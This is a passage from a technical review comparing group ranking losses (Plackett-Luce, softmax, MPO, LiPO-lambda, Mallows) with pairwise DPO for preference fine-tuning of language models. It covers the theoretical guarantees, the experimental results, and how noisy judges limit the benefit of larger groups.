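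A small error in the weights doesn't guarantee good choices either. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which picking the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons the dataset contains. A pessimistic version, which lowers the estimate for responses that the data cover poorly, has a loss that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Larger groups would help only if they included those responses. A method that chooses the responses in each group itself can have a better guarantee.

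### Turning a long list into independent pairs

The simplest way to get a guarantee that improves with K is to split each ranking into independent pairs that share no responses. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses this idea in a system that converts preferences into rewards for an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The system keeps the set of all reward functions that fit the labels so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new response and these functions nearly agree on it, the system returns that reward without requesting a comparison. Otherwise, a judge compares the new response with a fixed reference response $m$ times, and the system calculates the reward from the share of wins.

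A list of K responses can hold K/2 copies of the new response and K/2 copies of the reference response. Pairing each new copy with a reference copy gives K/2 independent comparisons from one ranking. This reduces the upper bound on the number of queries to the judge by a factor equal to the smaller of K and $m$.

Wang and colleagues warn that this gain may be an artefact of the Plackett-Luce model, in which the judge makes a separate error for every copy. A person who saw four copies of one answer and four of another would almost certainly rank all four copies of the preferred answer first, which amounts to one comparison. The same concern applies to the champion algorithm above, which requests the winner of one group thousands of times and counts every reply as new evidence. The assumption of separate errors is more reasonable when the responses in the list differ, but splitting a ranking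 this way wastes much of its information.

### A guarantee that improves with K

Lee and colleagues designed M-AUPO (Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization) to use the whole ranking. In each of $T$ rounds, the algorithm receives a random prompt with $N$ candidate responses. It selects up to $K$ of them, and a Plackett-Luce judge ranks the selection. The reward is again a weighted sum of $d$ known features. After the last round, the policy picks the candidate with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. The *suboptimality gap* is the average true reward that this policy loses compared with always picking the best candidate.

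The algorithm selects the group $S$ by how much it could learn from it. In the version that splits rankings into pairs, the measure is, up to a constant,

$$f(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}\sigma'(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2_{H^{-1}}$$

Each term estimates how informative comparing responses $i$ and $j$ would be. The first factor, the slope of the sigmoid at the difference in estimated rewards, is largest when those rewards are equal. The second factor is a squared distance between the feature vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$. The matrix $H$ sums up the information from earlier rankings, and its inverse makes the distance large when the responses differ in features about which little is known.

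The algorithm starts with the pair that has the highest $f$, then repeatedly adds the response that raises $f$ most. It stops at K responses or when every addition would lower $f$. Because $f$ divides by the number of responses rather than pairs, a new response can raise it even if its comparisons are less informative than the current average comparison. A third response qualifies if its comparisons are on average at least a quarter as informative as the first pair's. The threshold rises to three eighths of the current average for a fifth response and approaches one half for very large groups.

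After receiving the ranking, M-AUPO updates the estimated weights with one gradient step for each Plackett-Luce draw or each pair. It doesn't refit the model to all earlier data, so the computation per round doesn't grow over time.

When every group is full, the leading term of the upper bound is

$$\text{gap}\ \lesssim\ \frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the group size halves the bound, and reaching a given gap takes K times fewer rankings than the same formula without K would require. This agrees with the result for a pool of $n$ responses, where a full ranking also divides the number of labels by K.

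The proof relates the selected group to the comparison that matters for the final policy, which is between the best candidate and the one the policy picks. M-AUPO could have selected just those two, so the group it selected has at least as high a value of $f$. Ranking the group reduces the remaining uncertainty by an amount related to $K f(S)$. These reductions sum to at most roughly $d$ over all rounds, because there are only $d$ weights to learn, so the average of $f$ over $T$ rounds is at most about $d/(KT)$. The square root of this average limits the uncertainty about the comparison that matters. Multiplying it by the error in the weights, about $\sqrt d$ on the appropriate scale, gives the bound.

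Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $d/(K\sqrt{T})$. They describe it as nearly matching the upper bound, but for full groups the two differ by a factor of $\sqrt K$, which is 2 for groups of four and 4 for groups of 16. The upper bound guarantees a saving in labels proportional to K, while the lower bound does not rule out a saving proportional to K². The larger saving seems impossible, because even numerical impressions of all K responses would give only K−1 units of Fisher information, so the error should shrink no faster than about $1/\sqrt K$. If so, the upper bound already has the right dependence on K and the lower bound is loose.

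The upper bound also has a second term, which is $d^2e^{6B}/T$ for the all-pairs version, where $B\ge 1$ limits the size of the weights. The Plackett-Luce version multiplies this term by $K^4$. The exponential arises because large weights allow very unequal rewards, which make comparisons less informative. In earlier guarantees, a factor of this kind multiplies the whole bound, so moving it into a term that shrinks as $1/T$ is an improvement. The term is still large, however. With five features, groups of five and $B=1$, the leading term exceeds it only after about 20 million rankings, ignoring constants and logarithms.

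### M-AUPO in experiments

The experiments used far fewer rankings, so they test whether larger groups help where the theorem guarantees little. In the synthetic test, each of 100 prompts had 100 candidates described by five features, and a simulated judge gave 200 rankings per run. Lee and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs. With both losses, the gap shrank as they raised the maximum group size from 2 to 3, 5, 7 and 10.

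They then tested M-AUPO on text, using 5,000 prompts from Nectar and 5,000 from TREC-DL, a collection of search questions with 100 candidate answers each. The language model Gemma-2B turned every answer into 2,048 features, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true rewards and the rankings. Averaged over ten runs of 20,000 rounds each, the gap again shrank as the maximum group size rose from 2 to 7.

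The printed figures compare selection methods at one maximum group size. Lower is better, and the figures for the two text datasets are on an adjusted scale:

| Selection method | Synthetic, K = 5, Plackett-Luce loss | Synthetic, K = 5, all-pairs loss | TREC-DL, K = 3 | Nectar, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DopeWolfe | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Current best and a random response | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
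| Random group | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Much of M-AUPO's performance comes from how it selects responses. In the synthetic test, choosing the five responses carefully instead of at random cut the gap by at least half. On Nectar, ranking three random responses worked no better than comparing the current best response with a random one. DopeWolfe did poorly partly because it treats every prompt as a separate problem. In a test with only one prompt, it slightly outperformed M-AUPO. On the text datasets, it also searched only a sample of at most 1,000 possible groups to keep computation manageable.

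M-AUPO worked better with the all-pairs loss (0.02) than with the Plackett-Luce loss (0.04), which seems to contradict the simulation by Zhu and colleagues. The second method in the table always compares two responses, so both losses are identical for it, yet its results still differ by 0.01. Differences of that size are probably chance or rounding. Only M-AUPO has a larger difference, and only M-AUPO uses the loss to decide which responses to rank. The all-pairs version calculates its selection measure exactly, but the Plackett-Luce version needs an average over all possible rankings of a group, which Lee and colleagues estimated from five sampled rankings. They attribute the worse result to this approximation.

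The experiment therefore gives a practical reason to split rankings into pairs when an algorithm has to choose its own groups. It doesn't show that an algorithm learns more from a given ranking by using the all-pairs loss. Splitting was also faster, taking 1.3 seconds for 200 rounds with groups of up to ten, compared with 6.9 seconds for the Plackett-Luce version.

M-AUPO didn't always select the largest group allowed. In a synthetic test with a limit of 50, it selected an average of 19 responses in the Plackett-Luce version and 22 in the all-pairs version. On Nectar, it could select all seven responses but selected 4.8 on average, because the rest added too little to the measure. On TREC-DL, with 100 responses to choose from, it nearly always selected the full seven.

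### What the theorems assume

The linear reward is the assumption most clearly at odds with practice, because the theorems assume fixed features, while real reward models and policies change theirs during training. Larger groups still helped in the TREC-DL and Nectar experiments, which relax this assumption a little, since the true reward came from a different network and need not be a weighted sum of Gemma's features. But none of the theorems directly covers preference fine-tuning, because the final policy in all these guarantees only picks from a list of candidates, while a model trained with DPO or a group softmax has to write its own responses.

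The guarantees for rankings also assume that labels follow the Plackett-Luce model. The experiments by Zhu et al. and Lee et al. used rankings from simulated judges, so the results don't show whether people's rankings are reliable enough to give the same benefit.

Finally, each theorem counts a ranking as one label whatever its length. One can instead count the responses that the judge has to read by multiplying the number of labels by K:

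| Feedback | Labels needed | Responses to read |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | Same order for every K | Grow in proportion to K |
| Top $m$ ranked | Fall as 1/$m$ | Grow as K/$m$ |
| Full ranking | Fall as 1/K | Same order for every K |

Measured by the number of responses judged, M-AUPO's bound no longer improves with K. If a judge reads 12,000 responses, the leading term is the same whether they are grouped into 6,000 pairs or 1,500 rankings of eight. The rankings have an advantage in Fisher information, but it is a constant factor, which these bounds ignore.

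Even counting the responses that the judge reads leaves out some of the computation that active selection requires. M-AUPO selected three TREC-DL answers per question after computing features for 100 existing candidates. In preference fine-tuning, the model would have to generate those 100 responses first, and 97 of them would never receive a label.

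## Do group losses beat pairwise losses in experiments?

The theorems don't cover models that write their own answers. Researchers have tested this case by fine-tuning language models with group losses and with DPO, and most report that the group loss performs better. But in many of these comparisons, DPO trains on two responses per prompt and the group loss on four to 16, so the results don't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the extra responses.

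### The same eight responses for every loss

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2024 experiments with LiPO-lambda, the all-pairs loss that weights some pairs more than others. They fine-tuned T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model that is small by today's standards, to summarise Reddit posts and to act as a helpful assistant in dialogue. The model generated eight responses to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, compared every response with every other, and each response's label was its average chance of winning. They then trained with each loss on the same eight responses, using every pair for the pairwise losses.

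Two judges measured how often a trained model's answer beat the reference answer in the dataset. One was the reward model itself. The other was PaLM 2, a large Google language model that had no part in labeling the data. The win rates, in percent, were:

| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with soft target | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
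| Plackett-Luce | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| All pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| LiPO-lambda | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The Plackett-Luce loss did no better than the all-pairs loss. LiPO-lambda did better than both, but it is a pairwise loss, so its advantage comes from how it weights the pairs. The weight combines a gain based on the labels with a discount based on rank, and results got worse when Liu and colleagues held either one constant.

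The softmax with a soft target did badly. Liu and colleagues suggest that a softmax suits lists with only a few good items, such as search results with one click, but the target may also have contributed. Each response's target weight was its label divided by the sum of all eight labels. Even if the reward model is certain about every pair, the best response gets a weight of only 0.23, compared with 0.125 if all eight were equally good. With this target, the loss stops favoring a larger gap once the best response's implicit score is about 0.63 above that of an average response, whereas the all-pairs loss always favors a larger gap. The result is therefore weak evidence against the winner softmax, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

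The reward model's scores are somewhat suspect, because it also labeled the training data and was used to select which checkpoint (saved copy of the policy) to evaluate. A policy can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. With PaLM 2 as the judge, LiPO-lambda led the all-pairs loss by 1.2 points on summaries and 3.1 on dialogue, with a margin of error of about 1 point on each score. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the leads were 1.4 and 1.0 points. Human raters saw a larger difference in the summaries. Shown one from each of three models, they preferred LiPO-lambda's 40 percent of the time, the all-pairs model's 19 percent and the Plackett-Luce model's 16 percent, and the rest were ties. For dialogue, the figures were 27, 20 and 20 percent.

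Liu and colleagues also varied the group size on the summarisation task. All three losses did better with more than two responses, but only LiPO-lambda kept improving steadily as the groups grew. One plausible reason is that larger groups contain more pairs of nearly equal quality. The other two losses penalise misordering these pairs as heavily as any others, while LiPO-lambda gives them little weight.

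A last test used human rankings from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. The training set had 2,600 prompts with three ranked responses each. LiPO-lambda won 27.1 percent of comparisons with the reference answers, against 25.5 percent for the all-pairs loss and 23.5 percent for Plackett-Luce. There were only 155 test prompts, so the lead over the all-pairs loss is two or three prompts, and the test is too small to show which loss is better.

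### Larger models and larger claims

Later studies used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured them mainly on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions. A language model compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's answer to the same question and picks the better one. Such judges tend to favor longer answers, so researchers also report a *length-controlled* win rate, which adjusts for length.

Gupta and colleagues tested MPO, the loss that treats all the good responses as one block, on UltraFeedback. They included several other ways of using its four scored responses per prompt. The length-controlled win rates were:

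| Loss | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 14.9 | 16.3 |
| Winner softmax | 15.2 | 17.3 |
| Reward-softmax target | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| MPO, weighted by score | 20.3 | 20.1 |

Using all four responses didn't help by itself. Three of the five group methods scored below single-pair DPO on Mistral, and the winner softmax gained only 0.4 points on Llama. MPO gained 1.8 and 1.5 points on the two models. The weighted version, which gives more influence to responses whose scores are far from the group's average, gained more than 3 points on both.

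These rankings depend on the test. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical prompts, MPO scored 13.2 and DPO 12.7 with Mistral, but with Llama they were nearly equal, at 18.4 and 18.5. The reward-softmax target trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but beat it on MT-Bench with Mistral, 7.0 to 6.7, consistent with the earlier MT-Bench results for that loss.

MPO's best-known result comes from a second experiment, in which the model being trained wrote the responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced five answers per prompt, a reward model scored them, and MPO trained on the top two and the bottom two. The length-controlled win rate was 49.0 percent, compared with 40.3 for DPO. But Gupta and colleagues copied the DPO score from a paper on SimPO, another pairwise method. That paper appeared in May 2024, before the release of the reward model used for MPO, so the two methods learned from different labels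 and the 8.7-point gap can't be credited to the loss. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the gap was only 1.4 points, and the DPO score again came from the SimPO paper.

Three further tests by Gupta and colleagues address group size and amount of training more directly. MPO's win rate on Llama rose as the number of responses per prompt grew from two to eight. On Mistral, MPO was ahead of DPO at every checkpoint when both had trained for the same time. MPO with a quarter of the data also had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO with half of it. If MPO used four responses per prompt and DPO two, both had trained on the same number of responses. That would make this one of the few results that favor a group loss when the number of responses is equal, though it covers only one model and one benchmark.

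### When the pairwise version also improves

Tang and Feng compared losses derived from two models of choice. The first is the softmax model, which underlies DPO, the winner-softmax loss and the Plackett-Luce loss. The second, Mallows-RMJ, uses the order of the responses but not the gaps between their scores. Under Mallows-RMJ, each step down the true ranking multiplies a response's chance of being chosen by the same factor. With a factor of one half and five responses, the best is chosen 52 percent of the time, the second 26 percent and the last 3 percent.

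The loss that follows from this model is roughly a count of the responses that the policy scores above the winner. Training requires a smooth function, so Tang and Feng replace the count with a sum of sigmoids:

$$L=w(x)\sum_{i\neq 1}\sigma(s_i-s_1)$$

where response 1 is the winner and the weight $w(x)$ is larger for prompts on which preferences seem clear-cut. Each term is at most 1. When the policy strongly disagrees with a label, the sigmoid is nearly flat and the push is small, whereas DPO pushes hardest on exactly these pairs.

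Tang and Feng had Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on responses to UltraFeedback prompts, which a reward model ranked, and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge for the benchmarks:

| Loss | K | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 2 | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO, pairs from the top-two ranking | 5 | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Winner softmax | 5 | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
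| Plackett-Luce, top two | 5 | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Mallows, one pair | 2 | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Mallows, winner only | 5 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Mallows, top two | 5 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

The winner softmax beat DPO by 7.8 points in raw win rate but by only 0.1 points after adjustment for length, so most of its advantage on this benchmark probably came from longer answers. It also scored 3 points higher on Arena-Hard, although the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap.

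The best method in the table leads DPO by 12.8 points in the plain win rate. Replacing DPO's loss with the Mallows loss, still on single pairs, accounts for 8.5 of those points. Going from two responses to the winner of five adds 2.5 points, and also learning the runner-up adds 1.8. The richer feedback therefore accounts for only about a third of the lead, which a comparison of just the first and last rows would not show.

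Larger groups seemed to help modestly in Tang and Feng's tests. With top-two feedback, the win rate was 49.7 percent for groups of three and 53.0 for groups of five. Ranking more of the five responses didn't improve it further. The win rate was 52.6 percent when the top three were ranked and 51.1 when all five were. The standard error of each figure is about 1.7 points, so the decline could be chance. Training took 2.3 hours with pairs and 3.5 hours with groups of five.

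Results on other models were mixed. With Gemma-2-9B, the top-two Mallows loss beat DPO by 3.7 points in the plain win rate but trailed it by 2.4 in the length-adjusted win rate. With Mistral-7B, it beat DPO by 17.7 points in the plain win rate and 6.3 in the length-adjusted win rate, but by only 0.1 on Arena-Hard.

### Several losses on the same groups

Leng and colleagues published the most informative experiment so far in April 2026, because they trained the same models on the same groups with every loss. They took prompts from the preference data for Olmo 3 and collected responses from 16 models with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters. They then used a reward model's scores to choose the responses for the good and bad halves of each group, as described in the first section.

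Groups had 16 responses for the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models and eight for the 32-billion-parameter model, where computing power was limited. DPO trained on one good and one bad response picked at random. Leng and colleagues tried four values of beta for the two smaller models but only one for the largest. All main runs included a likelihood term on the good responses.

They also ran a stronger version of DPO, which they report in an appendix, with the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The averages over all benchmarks, which cover mathematics, reasoning, programming and following instructions, were:

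| Loss | Gemma 3, 4B | Olmo 3, 7B | Olmo 3.1, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Good responses only, no comparison | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |
| All pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| Margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |

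The softmax version here averages one S-DPO loss per good response. The margin loss applies the DPO formula to the mean score of the good half minus the mean score of the bad half.

Leng and colleagues conclude that training on groups consistently beats training on single pairs. Their results support this for the two Olmo models, where all four group losses beat the random pair by 1.0 to 3.5 points. But on the Gemma model, the softmax loss only tied with the random pair, and the other three scored 0.5 to 1.0 points below it.

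Even the tie on Gemma overstates how well the softmax loss did. It scored 32.8 at a checkpoint after 200 of the 1,139 training steps, but by the end of the run its average had fallen to 28.2, close to the model's starting score. DPO scored 32.8 at the end of training.

The results also don't show an advantage for the softmax loss over the all-pairs loss. The softmax scored 1.0 point higher on Gemma and 1.1 and 1.2 points lower on the Olmo models. Leng and colleagues report a single score for each setting, without error bars, and describe the group losses as largely comparable. Beta mattered far more. With the 7-billion-parameter model, raising beta from 2 to 15 lowered the best average from 52.0 to 45.6 for the all-pairs loss and from 50.9 to 43.8 for the softmax.

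### Where the gains appear

The gains over a random pair are mostly in mathematics. Each cell in the table below gives the average over the mathematics tests, then the average over all the others.

| Loss | Gemma 3, 4B | Olmo 3, 7B | Olmo 3.1, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 21.4 / 37.8 | 46.5 / 49.8 | 52.8 / 59.0 |
| DPO, best against worst | 21.4 / 36.3 | 51.1 / 50.2 | 59.4 / 57.7 |
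| Softmax | 21.7 / 37.8 | 52.6 / 49.7 | 58.5 / 58.3 |
| All pairs | 22.3 / 36.0 | 52.2 / 51.8 | 59.6 / 59.5 |

On both Olmo models, the softmax gained about 6 points in mathematics but nothing elsewhere, and it did worse at programming. On HumanEval+, a test of short programs, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.9 with the softmax and 74.5 with the random pair. The all-pairs loss gained 2.0 points outside mathematics on that model and 0.5 on the larger one. The prompts covered more than mathematics, but Leng and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint by its mathematics scores, then reported either that checkpoint or the last one, whichever had the higher overall average. They did this for every loss, so it shouldn't favor group losses, but it may partly explain why the gains were larger in mathematics.

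Comparing only the best response with the worst recovers most of the mathematics gain. On the 32-billion-parameter model, this scored 59.4 in mathematics, against 59.6 for all pairs, which used four times as many responses. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it closed 4.6 points of the 5.7-point gap. Using all pairs still leads overall by 1.5 points on the smaller Olmo model and 1.2 on the larger. The softmax leads by 0.4 on the smaller model and has no lead on the larger.

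The best-against-worst pair has an advantage over the groups because it uses the reward model's scores to pick the top and bottom responses. Leng and colleagues withheld those scores from the group losses. The pair may also be at a disadvantage because they report it only with beta at 2. That shouldn't matter for the Olmo models, since random-pair DPO did best at 2 on the smaller one and every loss used 2 on the larger. On Gemma, raising beta from 2 to 10 improved random-pair DPO from 31.8 to 32.8, so a higher beta could probably also improve the best-against-worst pair's score of 31.7.

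### From two responses to 16

Leng and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with smaller groups, again with half the responses good and half bad. For K = 2, the table gives the result for a random pair with the same beta as the rest of the column.

| K | All pairs | Softmax | MPO | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 43.3 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 50.9 | 49.4 | 45.4 |
| 8 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 50.9 | 49.8 |
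| 16 | 52.0 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 51.2 |

With the all-pairs loss, going from two responses to four gives 60 percent of the total gain, and going from two to eight gives over 90 percent. Performance with the softmax loss peaks at eight responses and then falls by 0.9 points. Leng and colleagues attribute the plateau to diminishing returns from additional comparisons and more noise.

Much of the margin loss's apparent 7.9-point gain from larger groups, the largest of the losses compared, is an artefact of beta. Its column uses a beta of 15, which suits groups of 16 but works poorly for pairs. A random pair with a better-suited beta of 2 scores 48.5, and the margin loss on 16 responses scores only 2.7 points higher. For the same reason, MPO's gain is 3.2 points rather than 5.2.

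Training on the best-against-worst pair reaches 50.5, about as well as the all-pairs loss does on groups of four. A developer who already has scores can gain roughly as much by choosing two responses carefully as by doubling the number of responses in training.

### The role of the likelihood term

The group losses depended on the likelihood term much more than DPO did. With the 7-billion-parameter model and beta at 2, the averages with and without it were:

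| Loss | K | With the term | Without it, best checkpoint | Without it, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 2 | 48.5 | 45.8 | 45.6 |
| All pairs | 16 | 52.0 | 45.7 | 11.3 |
| Softmax | 16 | 50.9 | 46.1 | 8.8 |
| MPO | 16 | 51.2 | 42.7 | 4.5 |
| Margin | 16 | 49.8 | 42.2 | 2.1 |

Without the term, DPO lost about 3 points and stayed there, while the group losses improved for the first 200 to 300 steps and then fell far below the model's starting average of 39.0. At the end of training, the model trained with the margin loss scored zero on 13 of the 15 tests. Even at the best checkpoints, using 16 responses was no better than using two, so the whole advantage of groups in this experiment depended on the term.

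The term could also create the advantage simply by giving the model more good answers to imitate. It applies to every good response, so a group of 16 provides eight such answers and a single pair provides one. Many of these answers came from models stronger than the one in training. But imitation alone doesn't account for the good scores, which required both the term and a comparison with bad responses. When Leng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on the good responses, it averaged 42.7, well below DPO with a random pair.

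This may also explain why the all-pairs loss did well here but poorly in the two previous studies, where it scored below DPO on a single pair. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Tang and Feng used a likelihood term with it. Both also appear to have put the pairs into the dataset as separate examples, the procedure that made OpenAI's reward model overfit. Liu and colleagues got good results from all pairs without a likelihood term. However, they kept each group together and evaluated the best checkpoint of each run instead of the last.

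### Responses from the model in training

In the experiments above, other models wrote the responses for Gemma and Olmo. Leng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which Qwen3-4B-Base wrote its own responses while it trained. For each mathematics problem it produced eight solutions, and a program marked them right or wrong. The number of good responses therefore varied from group to group. DPO used one random right-wrong pair from the eight, and the group losses used all eight. The averages over six mathematics tests were:

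| Loss | Without likelihood term | With likelihood term |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions only | 43.1 | – |
| DPO, random pair | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| All pairs | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| Softmax | 44.1 | 47.3 |
| MPO | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Margin | 46.6 | 47.6 |

This comparison is fairer than the first because every method uses the same eight solutions and the same marks. The group losses beat DPO by 0.9 to 1.9 points with the likelihood term and by 0.6 to 3.1 without it, so the benefit of groups doesn't depend on the term in this setting. The term helped the softmax most, moving it 0.7 points ahead of all pairs.

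Gains of this size are close to what chance might produce. Leng and colleagues tested the model every five steps over 100 steps and reported each method's highest score. Picking the best of about 20 checkpoints raises every score a little, by an amount that varies each time.

### Which comparisons are fair?

The table sorts these studies' main comparisons by what each study held equal. Differences are in points, and positive values mean the first method did better.

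| Comparison | Responses per prompt in training | Computation in training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiPO-lambda and all pairs, T5 | 8 and 8 | Equal | +1.0 to +3.1 (PaLM 2 as judge) |
| Softmax and all pairs, Gemma and Olmo | 16 and 16, or 8 and 8 | Equal | +1.0, −1.1, −1.2 |
| All pairs and best against worst, Gemma and Olmo | 16 and 2, or 8 and 2 | 8 or 4 times as much for all pairs | +0.1, +1.5, +1.2 |
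| Softmax and random pair, Qwen | 8 and 2 | More for the softmax | +1.6 |
| Winner softmax and DPO, Llama | 5 and 2 | About 1.5 times as much for the softmax | +7.8, or +0.1 adjusted for length |
| MPO and DPO for equal time, Mistral | More for MPO | Equal | MPO ahead |

The first two rows change only the loss. They give no reason to prefer a softmax to pairs, although weighting the pairs by quality and rank helped somewhat. The other rows also change the number of responses, and all but the last give the group method more computation. The gains in those rows probably come mostly from the additional responses, since the all-pairs loss gains about as much from a group as the softmax does.

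The gains might instead come from the additional computation. Leng and colleagues trained every method for the same number of steps, with 128 prompts per step. The best-against-worst run on the 7-billion-parameter model reached its highest reported average, 50.5, after 500 steps, when it had processed 128,000 responses. Further training didn't help, and the average ended at 50.2. The all-pairs run reached 52.0 after processing 2.3 million responses, 18 times as many. So longer training with one pair per prompt would probably not have closed the gap, but spending the same computation on new prompts might have.

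A tighter test would split each group of 16 into eight pairs that share no response and train DPO on all eight. It would use the same responses and labels as a group loss, with about the same computation, and would show whether the model gains anything from comparing each response with more than one other. A second control would train DPO on eight times as many prompts, with one pair each. Leng and colleagues (2026) ran neither control, and Qu and colleagues (2026) did not run DPO at all. Gupta and colleagues came closest to the second control when they found that MPO trained on a quarter of the data beat DPO trained on half.

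## When do noisy labels and similar responses cancel the gain?

When Leng and colleagues varied the group size, most of the gain had appeared by eight responses, and they attributed the plateau to diminishing returns and noise. Much of the plateau follows from the fact that each extra response improves the best one in the group by less than the previous one did, and a judge that makes mistakes finds only part of that improvement. Groups sampled from one model also contain many near-identical responses, which can distort a softmax loss even if the judge makes no mistakes.

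### The best of K responses

Suppose the quality of a model's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and measure it in standard deviations from the mean. The better of two responses with qualities $a$ and $b$ has quality

$$\max(a,b)=\frac{a+b}{2}+\frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

The first term averages zero. The difference $a-b$ has an average size of $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, about 1.13, so the better response lies 0.56 standard deviations above the mean on average. For K responses, the average quality of the best one is

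$$m_K=K\int x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of responses with quality below $x$. The formula multiplies by K because any of the responses can be the best, and the power K−1 appears because all the others must then fall below it.

| K | Best response, above the mean | Added by the last doubling | Lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
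| 2 | 0.56 | – | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Each doubling of the number of responses requires twice as many new responses as the last and adds less quality. The runner-up also gets closer in quality to the winner, so the winner label depends on a smaller difference.

### What a scorer's mistakes cost

These figures assume a judge who always recognises the best response. Suppose instead that the judge's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality. If we rescale the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the quality of a response with score $z$ is

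$$q=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;e$$

where $e$ is the part of quality that the score misses. Picking the highest score reveals nothing about $e$, which still averages zero, so the expected quality of the chosen response is $\rho\, m_K$. With $\rho=0.5$ and eight responses, the winner's score is 1.42 above the mean but its quality is only 0.71 above. The other half of its apparent lead is error. With 16 responses, this scorer finds a quality of 0.88, about the same as a perfect scorer finds with three.

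Preference losses use only the differences between responses to the same prompt, because anything those responses share cancels. The correlation between a judge's scores and the reference labels therefore matters within prompts, where it can be much lower than the overall figure people usually quote. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The reference labels were quality scores stored with the dataset. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 within a prompt. Most of the variation in both sets was between prompts, as some prompts had better answers than others. By Landesberg's figures, differences within prompts account for only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

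Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. The formula predicts that this share equals $\rho$ at every group size, which here is 27 percent. Ties may explain the shortfall, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two-thirds of the pairs tied scores.

The judge could detect a difference between the responses in many of these ties. When Landesberg also had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly, the tie rate fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent, and the share of the possible improvement that was captured rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. The set included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad response, which raised the totals. But where the scores had tied and the reference labels had not, direct comparison still picked the right response 78.5 percent of the time. Landesberg cautions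 that the benefit was less consistent in stricter tests with four responses and a limited number of comparisons.

A remedy that takes fewer resources is to use the probabilities that a model judge assigns to each possible score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges rate responses from 1 to 9. When only the most probable score counted, GPT-4o gave both responses the same score in 17 percent of the test pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35 percent. The average of all nine scores, weighted by probability, broke these ties correctly about 70 percent of the time for both models.

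### Why the best and worst keep much of the signal

A developer who doubts the scorer can keep only the responses with the highest and lowest scores. This discards most of the group, but the remaining label is more likely to be right. With $\rho=0.5$, the scorer orders a random pair correctly 67 percent of the time. For the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a group of eight, this rises to about 86 percent, because a score difference that large is rarely due to error alone.

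The Fisher information calculation from earlier shows how much of the group's signal survives. With normal errors and nearly equal rewards, learning which responses came first and last gives $2m_K^2$ units of information, and a full ranking gives the sum of the squared average positions of all K ranks. Only the ratios between the entries matter here:

| K | Gap between best and worst | Pair in the right order, ρ = 0.5 | Information, best and worst | Information, full ranking |
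|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 67% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 79% | 2.12 | 2.30 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 86% | 4.05 | 6.00 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 92% | 6.24 | 13.75 |

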